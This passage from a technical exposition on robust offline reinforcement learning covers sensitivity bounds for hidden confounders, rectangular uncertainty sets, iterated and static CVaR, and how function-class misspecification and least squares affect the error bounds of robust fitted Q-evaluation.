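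As the previous section showed, the factor $1-q$ cancels when these limits determine the level, so $\tau$ is $1/(1+\Lambda)$ in every state. The width of the limits still depends on $q$. At $\Lambda = 3$, an action that doctors choose 90 per cent of the time has limits of 0.93 and 1.2, and one they choose 10 per cent of the time has limits of 0.4 and 2.8. In the drug example the limits are 2/3 and 2, which put the true success rate between 1/3 and 2/3.

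A continuous action, such as a dose, has a probability density, which can exceed 1, so its odds are not defined. Bruns-Smith and Zhou therefore limit the ratio of the two densities directly, and the limits on the transition ratio become $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$.

### Hidden variables with and without memory

To extend the single-step derivation to many steps, Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume memoryless confounders. The hidden variable takes a new value at each step, which may depend on the current observed state but not on earlier states, actions or hidden values. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) give as examples of such confounders an accident during treatment and a supply shock that moves the price of oil. A genetic condition violates the assumption because it stays with the patient.

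When the hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step, averaging over it gives one transition kernel on the observed states, so a policy that uses only those states faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The adversary's choice at one step also leaves its choices at other steps unrestricted, which rectangularity requires.

An example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Half the patients have a hidden trait that makes them survive any month in which they take a drug and die in any month in which they do not. The reverse is true for the other half. Doctors decide by flipping a coin each month, so the trait does not influence treatment and $\Lambda = 1$ is correct. In the records, half the patients alive at the start of a month survive it on either treatment, so fitted Q-evaluation predicts that patients survive about one month on average under any policy. If everyone takes the drug for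 ten months, half survive all ten, and the true average is five. If patients alternate between drug and no drug, everyone is dead after two months and the true average is half a month, which is only half the supposed worst case.

Kausik and colleagues prove that when confounders have memory, the error of fitted Q-evaluation can be proportional to the number of steps, even with unlimited data, good coverage and recorded decisions that don't depend on the hidden variable. Bennett and colleagues assume that confounders are drawn afresh at each step, and cite Namkoong and colleagues' result that confounders with memory can change the value by an amount exponential in the number of steps.

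An analyst can sometimes detect this problem from the data. Memoryless confounding implies that the next observed state depends only on the current observed state and action, which is testable. In the example, the data would fail this test, because patients who survived a month on the drug always survive another. Adding the previous treatment to the state would fix the predictions from the second month on. If the hidden variable stays fixed throughout each trajectory, Kausik and colleagues show that one can group trajectories by type and estimate the value consistently.

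### Two actions and more than two

For a single state-action pair, the limits allow exactly the transition probabilities compatible with the records and the odds limit. But the worst cases for different actions in the same state must also be compatible with each other, since the action probabilities must sum to 1 for each value of the hidden variable. With two actions, the worst cases are always compatible, because a hidden value that multiplies the odds of treatment by $\Lambda$ divides the odds of no treatment by $\Lambda$. The robust value is then tight, meaning that some environment compatible with the assumptions attains it.

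With three actions, the lower bound can be loose. In Bruns-Smith and Zhou's counterexample, the actions have recorded frequencies of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and $\Lambda = 3$. In the worst case for each action, that action's odds are at one of the two limits for every value of the hidden variable. The first action then has probability 1/16 or 3/8, the second 1/7 or 3/5, and the third 1/4 or 3/4. None of the eight combinations sums to 1 (the closest sums to about 0.955), so no hidden variable can produce all three worst cases together. A robust value that assumes all three is still a valid lower bound but may be lower than necessary. This conflict matters for policies that randomise, because a policy that always takes the same action in a given state needs only one of the worst cases there.

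Bennett and colleagues avoid the conflict by limiting the transition kernel directly, without assuming anything about how people chose the recorded actions. This limit does not link the kernels of different actions, and the bounds are sharp for any number of actions, meaning they are the tightest that the data and the limit allow.

Sharp bounds can still be wide, because they are sharp only for the assumption behind them. In the drug example, applying $\Lambda = 3$ directly to the kernel puts the success rate between 1/6 and 5/6, while applying the same $\Lambda$ to the odds gave 1/3 to 2/3. An analyst with an opinion about how doctors choose treatments should first convert it into limits on transitions. Here the weights lie between 2/3 and 2, so a kernel limit of $\Lambda = 2$ is enough and gives a range of 1/4 to 3/4.

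### Choosing Λ

Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe a common way to choose $\Lambda$, which they credit to Hsu and Small. The analyst measures how strongly a recorded variable influences decisions and chooses $\Lambda$ by comparison. For example, one can predict treatment with and without a patient's smoking status and see how much the odds change. If smoking has an effective $\Lambda$ of 1.5, and a doctor does not believe that any unrecorded variable has twice its explanatory power, the analyst might choose $\Lambda = 3$. But "twice" could also mean the combined effect of two independent variables that are each as strong as smoking, which would give $\Lambda = 1.5^2 = 2.25$ because effects on the odds multiply.

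We cannot tell from the data how large the uncertainty set should be. In the drug example, we would record a 50 per cent success rate if frailty mattered as described, but also if there were no hidden variable and the drug helped half of all patients. Kausik and colleagues make this precise with two environments that generate identical data but in which the same policy has different values, and the difference grows in proportion to the number of steps.

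Analysts therefore often compute results for several values of $\Lambda$ to see where the conclusion changes. Bruns-Smith and Zhou did this with intensive-care records of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their data cover the 72 hours after onset and 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The reward is $+1$ for leaving the hospital and $-1$ for death.

At $\Lambda = 1$, fitted Q-iteration's policy had a clearly positive estimated value for most patients. At $\Lambda = 2$, the average worst-case value of this policy was slightly negative, so it could do more harm than good if there is a moderately strong hidden variable. The policy optimised for $\Lambda = 2$ still had a positive average, although nearly 1,000 starting states had estimated values of $-1$ or lower. At $\Lambda = 3$, most estimates were negative even for the robust policy.

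These numbers are rough. Many of the estimates at $\Lambda = 3$ fell below $-1$, which no admissible kernel could produce because a patient can die only once, so these estimates must include fitting error as well as caution. An unrecorded chronic illness would also violate the memoryless assumption. Bruns-Smith and Zhou say the study is not a medical analysis.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou built a simulation with four actions and a hidden variable, in which the smallest valid $\Lambda$ is known to be 3, and used the confounded data to warm-start an online learner. Compared with learning without the data, using robust upper bounds computed from them cut the learner's cumulative regret by more than half, while treating them as unconfounded made it more than ten times as large.

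### How the worst case grows with the horizon

The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities. If each can change by a factor of up to $\Lambda$, the probability of a path of $h$ steps can change by a factor of up to $\Lambda^h$. With $\Lambda = 2$, this is a factor of 1,024 over ten steps.

Reaching this maximum requires every step to have a transition unlikely enough that its probability can double. A fair coin flip has no such transition, because the probability of heads can fall by at most half, to 0.25, so the probability of tails can rise only to 0.75. The probability of ten tails in a row can therefore rise by a factor of at most $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

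The meaning of $\Lambda$ therefore depends on the length of a step. If an analyst chooses $\Lambda = 2$ for daily decisions and then divides the same records into four-hour steps without changing $\Lambda$, the allowed change over one day rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 64.

The value of a policy usually falls much more slowly than these factors suggest. Bruns-Smith and Zhou study a model in which the next state is $\theta$ times the current one plus normally distributed noise, and the reward is proportional to the next state. The adversary does best by lowering the mean of the noise by the same amount at every step. The total loss in value depends on how long the effect of each shift lasts. The table shows the undiscounted gap between the ordinary and robust values as a multiple of the single-step gap.

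| θ | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (shocks fade) | 18 | 38 |
| 1 (shocks persist) | 55 | 210 |
| 1.5 (shocks grow) | 320 | about 19,900 |

The gap grows linearly with the horizon when shocks fade, quadratically when they persist and exponentially when they grow. As $\Lambda$ increases, the gap in the same model grows no faster than $\log\Lambda$ at any horizon. The number of steps can therefore matter more than the exact choice of $\Lambda$, although Bruns-Smith and Zhou caution that the model is very simple.

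Kausik and colleagues find quadratic growth in a more general setting with rewards between 0 and 1. With an odds limit of $1+\varepsilon$ and $H$ steps, their worst-case error for a lower bound on the value is of order $\varepsilon H^2$. Each step can move a probability of order $\varepsilon$ to a worse state, which can reduce the total later reward by up to $H$.

### CVaR at every step and CVaR of the total

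The robust Bellman operator applies a CVaR at each step, an approach known as dynamic or iterated CVaR. A large literature on risk instead uses static CVaR, the average total return over the worst fraction of complete trajectories. The two can differ greatly.

Suppose two fair coin flips each pay 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let $\tau = 0.5$. The total is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4, so its mean is 1. The CVaR of the total is the average over the worst half of the probability. That half is made up of the 1/4 on a total of 0 and another 1/4 from a total of 1, so the CVaR is 0.5.

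The step-by-step calculation starts with the last flip. Its worst half is tails, so it is worth 0. The first flip then pays 1 or 0, with nothing added from the last flip, and its worst half is also tails, so the step-by-step CVaR is 0. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines the criterion for longer problems by nesting the CVaRs in the same way.

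Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, showed that the CVaR of the total also has a robust interpretation. Let $\delta_t$ be the factor by which the adversary changes the transition probability at step $t$. For a total reward $Z$ over $h$ steps, their result is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(Z) = \min_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_\delta[Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_1 \delta_2 \cdots \delta_h \le \eta \ \text{ on every path}.$$

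The adversary has one budget $\eta$ for the whole path, which is 2 in the coin example. If it uses the whole budget to make tails certain on the first flip, the second flip must stay fair, and the expected total is 0.5. In the step-by-step version, the adversary gets a new factor of 2 for each flip, so it makes tails certain both times.

### Are rectangular sets too conservative?

Chow and colleagues call rectangular sets very conservative because they allow the worst case to happen at every step. Longer sequences of flips support this criticism. The next table compares three adversaries that can each use a factor of 2, but under different rules.

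| Fair flips | Mean total | One budget of 2 per path | Ratio between 1/2 and 2 at each step | Ratio between 0 and 2 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 46 | 25 | 0 |

Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over 100 flips, so even the worst half of the totals averages 46. The step-by-step CVaR doesn't account for this cancellation and gives 0 for any number of flips. The two-sided set, which keeps the probability of heads to at least half its original value, gives 25.

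Whether 25 is too cautious depends on the risk that concerns the analyst. If the concern is bad luck in a known environment, the CVaR of the total is the natural measure. But a change in the environment persists across steps. If the coin at deployment lands heads only 40 per cent of the time, the expected total over 100 flips is 40. This is below the supposed worst case of 46, because small biases at every flip together exceed a single budget of 2. A rectangular two-sided set with $\Lambda = 1.25$ includes this coin and gives a lower bound of exactly 40. Memoryless confounding is similar, since it can bias every transition in the same direction. In such cases, it is realistic to let the adversary act at every step, and the excess caution comes from letting it choose separately for each state and action.

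Rectangular sets also make computation easier because they allow dynamic programming, in which a single robust Q-function summarises everything that follows a state and action. According to Chow and colleagues, solving robust Markov decision processes without rectangularity is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm for all of them is unlikely to exist.

The CVaR of the total is also not time-consistent, and the best policy for it generally depends on the history, as *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) notes. Suppose that a flip pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, after which the player chooses between a sure 0.4 and another such flip. At level 0.75, the best plan is to flip again after tails and take the sure payment after heads. Its CVaR is 0.8, against 0.73 for always taking the sure payment and 0.67 for always flipping. But once tails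 has come up, the CVaR of the remaining payment is 0.4 for the sure payment and 0.33 for the flip, so the player now prefers the sure payment, contrary to the plan. With a rectangular set, a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later step.

Chow and colleagues tried to recover dynamic programming by adding the current risk level to the state. If the adversary uses a factor $\xi$ on one transition, the level changes from $\tau$ to $\tau\xi$ to track the budget left for the rest of the path. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found an error in the proof that this method gives an optimal policy. The recursion correctly evaluates a fixed policy that ignores the adversary's choices. When the algorithm optimises, however, it chooses the best action after the adversary has decided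 how to divide the budget. This can make the computed value too high, and a finer grid of risk levels does not fix the problem.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to policies that react to the risk level. With such policies, the recursion can overstate value even when it only evaluates a given policy. They also construct a problem in which no such policy is optimal for every starting risk level.

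According to Hau and colleagues, methods that add the reward earned so far to the state are still correct. A regression-based version would have to learn a value for every combination of state, action and past reward, while the rectangular set requires only the usual Q-function of state and action.

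## What happens when the function class cannot represent the worst-case values?

Each round of robust fitted Q-evaluation has two steps. A quantile regression, which fits a conditional quantile where least squares fits a conditional mean, estimates the threshold for every state-action pair. A least-squares regression then fits the next Q-function to targets computed from those thresholds. The fit is reliable only if the function class contains a function close to the conditional mean of the regression target. Part of the gap between the class and this mean arises because the algorithm computes the targets from estimated thresholds, and the rest arises because the class may be unable to represent the worst-case values even with exact thresholds.

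### The error from an estimated threshold

Let $f$ be the current estimate of the Q-function, $v(s')$ the next-state value it implies, and $b(s,a)$ an estimate of the threshold $\beta(s,a)$. For a recorded transition to $s'$, the regression target is

$$y = r + \frac{\gamma}{\Lambda}\,v(s') + \gamma\left(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\left(b + \frac{1}{\tau}\,(v(s')-b)_-\right).$$

Its conditional mean is

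$$\mathcal{T}_b f(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] + \gamma\left(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\left(b + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(v(s')-b)_-\right]\right),$$

where the expectations are under the nominal kernel, given $(s,a)$. If $b = \beta$, this is the robust Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{rob}}f$. Any other threshold can only make it lower.

Least squares therefore estimates $\mathcal{T}_b f$, which may lie outside the function class even if $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{rob}} f$ lies inside it. According to Bennett and colleagues, the proofs of Bruns-Smith and Zhou and of Panaganti and colleagues rule this out by assuming completeness for all thresholds, meaning that the class contains $\mathcal{T}_b f$ for every $f$ in the class and every feasible $b$.

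That is a very strong assumption. Suppose any function with values between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is a feasible threshold. As $b(s,a)$ rises from 0 to $\beta(s,a)$, the mean $\mathcal{T}_b f(s,a)$ takes every value from $r + \frac{\gamma}{\Lambda}\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ up to the robust value. The threshold can vary separately at each state-action pair, so the class must contain every function between these two limits. The limits differ where the lower CVaR is positive, and a linear class with fewer features than there are such pairs cannot contain all these functions. Restricting the thresholds to a small class of their own weakens the requirement but does not remove it.

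Bennett and colleagues assume only robust completeness, which requires the function class to contain $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{rob}}f$ for every $f$ in it. They treat the regression on estimated thresholds as slightly misspecified and show that the misspecification is quadratic in the threshold error.

We can derive the constant directly. Let $F$ be the distribution function of $v(s')$ given $(s,a)$. Raising $b$ slightly changes the expression in the large brackets at rate $1 - F(b)/\tau$, so the shortfall is

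$$\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{rob}}f - \mathcal{T}_b f = \gamma\left(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\frac{1}{\tau}\int_{\beta}^{b}\left(F(x)-\tau\right)dx.$$

If $v(s')$ has a density of at most $\bar p$ between $\beta$ and $b$, then $F(x)$ differs from $\tau$ by at most $\bar p\,|x-\beta|$. Since $1/\tau = 1+\Lambda$, the factors in front of the integral multiply to $\gamma(\Lambda - 1/\Lambda)$, and

$$0 \;\le\; \mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{rob}}f - \mathcal{T}_b f \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\left(\Lambda-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\bar p\,(b-\beta)^2.$$

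Suppose next-state values are uniform between 0 and 10, so the density is 0.1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A threshold error of 1 lowers the regression mean by 0.0675 at $\Lambda = 2$, by 0.17 at $\Lambda = 4$ and by 0.4 at $\Lambda = 9$. An error of 0.1 lowers it by a hundredth as much.

The density matters because if many outcomes share the value at the threshold, $F$ jumps there and the shortfall can be proportional to the threshold error itself. In the earlier example with five equally likely values and $\Lambda = 2$, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 lowers the estimated CVaR by 0.1, and raising it to 3 lowers the estimate by 0.2.

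In their appendix, Bennett and colleagues obtain the square from a lemma that assumes a margin condition. This condition requires that the probability of the next-state value being within $t$ of its threshold, but not equal to it, is at most a constant times $t$. Their main error bound for robust fitted Q-evaluation, Theorem 3.4, relies on this lemma but does not list the condition among its assumptions. The condition must also hold for the estimated values in every round, not just for the true robust values.

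The lemma also falls short because it bounds an average over state-action pairs, while least squares requires a bound on the mean square. If the largest threshold error is $\epsilon$, the shortfall at a pair is at most of order $\epsilon$ times the probability that the next-state value lies within $\epsilon$ of the threshold. Squaring this and averaging over pairs gives order $\epsilon^3$ under the margin condition, so the root-mean-square error is only guaranteed to be of order $\epsilon^{3/2}$. Bounding the density separately at each pair, as in the derivation above, restores the $\epsilon^2$ bound.

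If the regressions were exact, an error in the threshold could only lower the estimate. With the iteration started from zero, each round would produce a function no higher than the robust operator would, so the final estimate would still be a lower bound. This is no longer guaranteed when the fit is restricted to a function class.

### Least squares with a small misspecification

Least squares does not require the function class to contain the regression mean. With unlimited data, it finds the function in the class with the smallest mean squared distance from the regression mean. With finite data, a textbook theorem that Bennett and colleagues cite bounds the root-mean-square error by a constant times the sum of the critical radius $\varepsilon_n$, which measures the statistical error, and the distance from the regression mean to the nearest function in the class.

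Under robust completeness, the class contains $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{rob}}f$, which is within $\kappa\epsilon^2$ of the regression mean, where $\kappa = \frac{\gamma}{2}(\Lambda - 1/\Lambda)\bar p$. The fitted function is therefore within order $\varepsilon_n + \kappa\epsilon^2$ of the regression mean, and its distance from $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{rob}}f$ is at most $\kappa\epsilon^2$ larger. A quantile regression whose error falls only as $n^{-1/4}$ contributes an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is as small as the statistical error of a simple parametric class.

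This argument holds even if the thresholds do not converge to the correct values. If the class of threshold functions is too simple, and the largest threshold error stays at 1 however large the dataset is, the regression mean in the uniform example stays 0.0675 too low at $\Lambda = 2$. This error enters the regression in every round.

### When robust completeness itself fails

Bennett and colleagues also prove a version of their bound that requires robust completeness to hold only approximately. They define $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}$ as the largest distance, over all $f$ in the class, from $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{rob}}f$ to the nearest function in the class, where distance is root-mean-square under the data distribution. This is the robust counterpart of the inherent Bellman error, which measures the violation of completeness in Chen and Jiang's non-robust analysis.

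To see what remains with unlimited data, assume exact thresholds and let $e_k = f_k - \mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{rob}}f_{k-1}$ be the error of round $k$. Let $U^-$ be the worst-case kernel for the true robust value. The robust operator uses the lowest expectation over all admissible kernels, so using $U^-$ instead can only raise the result. Subtracting the Bellman equation for $Q^-$ gives

$$f_k - Q^- \;\le\; e_k + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{U^-}\left[f_{k-1} - Q^-\right].$$

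Repeating this step for every round shows that the overestimate of the policy's value is at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{d_t^-}[e_{K-t}] + \frac{\gamma^K}{1-\gamma},$$

where $d_t^-$ is the distribution of the state-action pair that the policy reaches at step $t$ under $U^-$. With unlimited data, each $e_k$ has a root-mean-square size of at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}$ on the data distribution. If the concentrability $C$ bounds the ratio of $d_t^-$ to the data distribution at every step, the overestimate that remains after many rounds is at most

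$$\frac{\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}} = 0.05$, this is 1, a tenth of the highest possible return. Bennett and colleagues require coverage only for the discounted average of the visited states, but their bound has a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Underestimates are harder to bound. Their inequality involves the kernel that is worst for the current estimate $f_{k-1}$, so the data must also cover the states the policy would visit under those kernels. Bennett and colleagues use $U^-$ in both directions, but the inequality justifies this only for overestimates. Overestimates are the more dangerous error when people will read the value as a guaranteed minimum.

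The formula is the same as for ordinary fitted Q-evaluation, but both quantities in it change. The concentrability coefficient $C$ now compares the data with visits under the worst-case kernel. At $\Lambda = 2$, if a state can be reached only through ten unlikely transitions, $\sqrt{C}$ can be as large as $\sqrt{2^{10}} = 32$, even when the data were collected with the policy being evaluated.

The completeness error can also be positive for the robust operator when it is zero for the ordinary one. Suppose that an action has a setting $x$ between 0 and 1, leads to a state worth 10 with probability $x$, and otherwise leads to a state worth 0. There is no immediate reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The ordinary Bellman operator gives $9x$, so functions that are linear in $x$ represent it exactly. At $\Lambda = 2$, the adversary can halve the probability of the good state or double that of the bad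 one, whichever limit it reaches first. The robust operator therefore gives

$$9\max\left(\frac{x}{2},\; 2x-1\right),$$

which has a kink at $x = 2/3$. Every straight line misses this function by at least 1.5 somewhere. With data spread evenly over $x$, the least-squares line is $8x - 1$. At $x = 2/3$ it gives 4.33, although the true worst-case value is 3, and more data will not close the gap.

The same thing happens in any problem whose transition probabilities, and therefore ordinary expectations, are linear in some features. The lower CVaR is a maximum, over thresholds, of expressions that are each linear in the features, so it is convex in the features. It is linear only if the same threshold is optimal everywhere.

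Adding the feature $\max(0, x - 2/3)$ would solve the problem at $\Lambda = 2$. But the kink is at $x = \Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$, so it moves to 0.8 at $\Lambda = 4$. The smallest maximum error a straight line can achieve also grows with $\Lambda$ and equals $4.5(\Lambda-1)/(\Lambda+1)$. An analyst who compares results across several values of $\Lambda$ therefore needs a class flexible enough for all of them. Otherwise, part of the change in the estimated value may come from changes in how well the class fits.

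### How least squares amplifies misspecification

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that, for least squares, a better analysis could not remove the factor $\sqrt{C}$ in front of the completeness error. The setting is a single regression whose training and test data have the same conditional mean $f^\star$ but different input distributions. The density ratio between test and training inputs is at most $C$, and the class contains a function $\bar f$ that is within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of $f^\star$ at every input.

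The mean squared error of $\bar f$ is at most $\varepsilon_\infty^2$ on any test distribution. But least squares may select a function whose squared error on the test distribution is arbitrarily close to $C\varepsilon_\infty^2$, even with unlimited data and a class of only two functions. In the example that shows this, $\bar f$ is wrong by $\varepsilon_\infty$ everywhere, while the other function is exactly right except on a fraction $1/C$ of inputs, where it is wrong by almost $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_\infty$. Least squares selects the other function because its average error on the training data is slightly smaller, but the test distribution puts all its weight on the inputs where that function is wrong. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification.

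If we know only that some function in the class is close to $f^\star$ on average over the training data, any method that has to return a function from the class can suffer the same amplification, because the class might contain only the bad competitor. Bennett and colleagues define $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}$ as such an average, so a different regression method cannot in general remove the factor $\sqrt{C}$ from their bound. A different method may help more if we instead have a bound on the largest error at any state-action pair.

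### Where the quantile error belongs in the bound

Theorem 3.4 bounds the error of robust fitted Q-evaluation by a sum that includes the critical radius and the squared quantile error, where the quantile error is the error of the estimated thresholds. The bound multiplies the critical radius by $\sqrt{C}$ but not the squared quantile error. The amplification result casts doubt on whether the squared quantile error can avoid this factor. An estimated threshold produces exactly the kind of misspecification that Amortila and colleagues study, because the class contains $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{rob}}f$, which is within $\kappa\epsilon^2$ of the regression mean at every state-action pair.

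The proof measures the distance from the regression mean to the nearest function in the class over the states that the policy visits under the worst-case kernel. It then applies the least-squares theorem as if the theorem controlled the error over those states. But the regression minimises error over the recorded data. The theorem gives an error of order $\varepsilon_n + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}} + \kappa\epsilon^2$ on the data distribution, and moving to the worst-case distribution multiplies the entire sum by $\sqrt{C}$. The proof therefore supports

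$$\sqrt{C}\left(\varepsilon_n + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}} + \kappa\epsilon^2\right)$$

as the error of one round.

A small example shows that the factor can arise even when robust completeness holds exactly. The example has $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Lambda = 2$ and two state-action pairs, one rare and one common. Neither pair gives an immediate reward, and both lead to absorbing states, which the system never leaves and whose values are uniform between 0 and 10. The true robust value of both pairs is 3. If both thresholds are off by 1, the regression mean is 2.9325. The rare pair makes up 4 per cent of the data, the common pair 92 per cent and the absorbing states 4 per cent. The policy always starts at the rare pair, so $C = 25$.

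The class contains two functions, which are both correct on the absorbing states, where we also assume exact thresholds.

| | Value at the common pair | Value at the rare pair | Mean squared distance from the regression mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 3 | 3 | 0.00437 |
| Competitor | 2.9325 | 3.2565 | 0.00420 |

Robust completeness holds because the robust operator uses only the two functions' values at the next states and maps both functions to the correct one. Least squares still selects the competitor, even with unlimited data. The estimate at the rare pair is too high by about 0.26, nearly four times the downward shift of 0.0675 that the threshold error caused. That shift alone would have made the estimate more cautious, but least squares turned it into an overestimate.

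If we make the rare pair rarer and adjust the competitor to match, the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{C}$ while the threshold error stays the same, so no constant independent of $C$ can make the printed placement of $\sqrt{C}$ correct in general. Correcting the placement has little effect on the rate when the quantile error falls as $n^{-1/4}$, because its square then falls as fast as the statistical error, which already has the factor $\sqrt{C}$. With a slower quantile estimator, the squared quantile error is the leading term, and the correction multiplies it by $\sqrt{C}$.

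### Disagreement-based regression

Amortila and colleagues avoid the amplification by changing how the regression compares functions. In their construction, the bad competitor wins because it collects many small advantages over $\bar f$ on inputs where both functions are nearly right. Their method, disagreement-based regression, ignores inputs where two functions differ by less than a chosen width $h$. It selects

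$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\,\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge h\right]\left\{(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\right\},$$

where $f$ and $g$ both range over the function class. Each candidate $f$ competes against every other function $g$ on the inputs where the two disagree, and the method chooses the candidate whose worst comparison is best.

In the example above, the misspecification is 0.0675, and the recommended width is three times that, about 0.20. The two functions differ by only 0.0675 at the common pair, which is less than the width, so the comparison excludes that pair. They differ by 0.2565 at the rare pair, where the correct function is much closer to the regression mean. Disagreement-based regression therefore chooses the correct function.

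Suppose $f$ and $\bar f$ differ by at least $2\varepsilon_\infty$ at some input. Since $\bar f$ is within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of the truth, $f$ must be wrong by at least $\varepsilon_\infty$, so it can't be more accurate than $\bar f$ there. Therefore $\bar f$ loses no comparison by more than sampling error. The selected function's worst comparison is at least as good as $\bar f$'s, so it cannot lose to $\bar f$ by much either. It may still be inaccurate at inputs where the comparison ignores its difference from $\bar f$, but with $h = 3\varepsilon_\infty$ its error at those inputs is below $4\varepsilon_\infty$.

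For a finite class, this gives a mean squared test error of at most

$$17\,\varepsilon_\infty^2 + O\left(\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The density ratio still multiplies the statistical error, which disappears as the data grow, but no longer multiplies the misspecification. The 17 is an approximation factor, which compares the squared error that remains with unlimited data with that of a good function in the class. Another version of the method reduces it to 10, at the cost of a slower statistical rate. Amortila and colleagues do not know the optimal factor for this problem. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári devoted a 2023 paper to the optimal factors in misspecified off-policy value estimation.

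Ordinary least squares may be the better choice when the density ratio is small. Its squared error with unlimited data is at most $C\varepsilon_\infty^2$, which is below $17\varepsilon_\infty^2$ when $C < 17$.

To learn a policy offline, Amortila and colleagues add the same filter to an algorithm that looks for a function with a small Bellman error. Each candidate $f$ supplies its own regression targets, $r + \gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')$, and competes against every $g$ in predicting them. They assume that the class contains a function within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of its own Bellman image, and that it can represent the Bellman image of each of its members to the same accuracy. The greedy policy $\hat\pi$ of the selected function then satisfies

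$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; O\left(\frac{\varepsilon_\infty}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Without the filter, the first term would be $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. The improvement depends on defining coverage by density ratios. Under a weaker coverage condition that compares only the average Bellman errors of functions on the two distributions, earlier lower bounds imply that sample-efficient methods cannot avoid the amplification.

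The method isn't practical yet. The filter makes the objective neither smooth nor convex, and Amortila and colleagues know of no efficient way to optimize it. The theorem covers only finite function classes. The analyst must also choose a width that suits the unknown $\varepsilon_\infty$, although a data-driven choice achieves almost the same guarantee.

Amortila and colleagues consider only the ordinary Bellman operator, but their regression theorem also applies to one round of robust fitted Q-evaluation. Suppose the class represents every robust Bellman image to within $\varepsilon_\infty$ at every state-action pair. The regression mean is then within $\varepsilon_\infty + \kappa\epsilon^2$ of the class, and disagreement-based regression has a root-mean-square error of at most $\sqrt{17}\,(\varepsilon_\infty + \kappa\epsilon^2)$, plus the statistical term, on the states the policy visits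 in the worst case. Unlike the bound in Theorem 3.4, this one does not multiply the squared quantile error by $\sqrt{C}$. The targets have a range of order $\Lambda/(1-\gamma)$, which enlarges the statistical term.

### Removing the completeness condition by reweighting

Completeness would not be necessary if projection onto the function class preserved the Bellman operator's contraction. In *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) preserve the contraction for ordinary fitted Q-evaluation by changing only the regression weights.

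Least squares finds the nearest function in a norm that weights state-action pairs by their frequency in the data. The Bellman operator may not contract in that norm, but it does if the weights follow the pairs that the policy visits. Let $P_\pi$ be the transition kernel from one state-action pair to the next when the policy chooses the actions. Let $d_\rho$ be the distribution of pairs visited when the policy starts from the recorded states, with each step weighted $\rho$ times as much as the one before. This distribution is a mixture that puts weight $\rho$ on its own successor distribution, $d_\rho P_\pi$, so no pair can be more than $1/\rho$ times as frequent in $d_\rho P_\pi$ as in $d_\rho$. A Bellman update therefore multiplies the root-mean-square difference between two functions under $d_\rho$ by at most $\gamma/\sqrt{\rho}$. Projection onto a convex class in the same norm never increases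 this difference, so the two steps together contract if $\rho$ is above $\gamma^2$.

The two-state example from the beginning shows the effect. Its class assigns $\theta$ to state 1 and $2\theta$ to state 2, and ordinary fitted Q-evaluation multiplies $\theta$ by 1.08 each round. With $\rho = 0.9$, the occupancy weights are 0.05 for state 1 and 0.95 for state 2, since the process stays in state 2 once it gets there. The weighted fit is

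$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.05\times 1 + 0.95\times 2}{0.05\times 1^2 + 0.95\times 2^2}\times 1.8\,\theta \approx 0.91\,\theta,$$

so the estimate converges to the correct value of zero even though completeness still fails.

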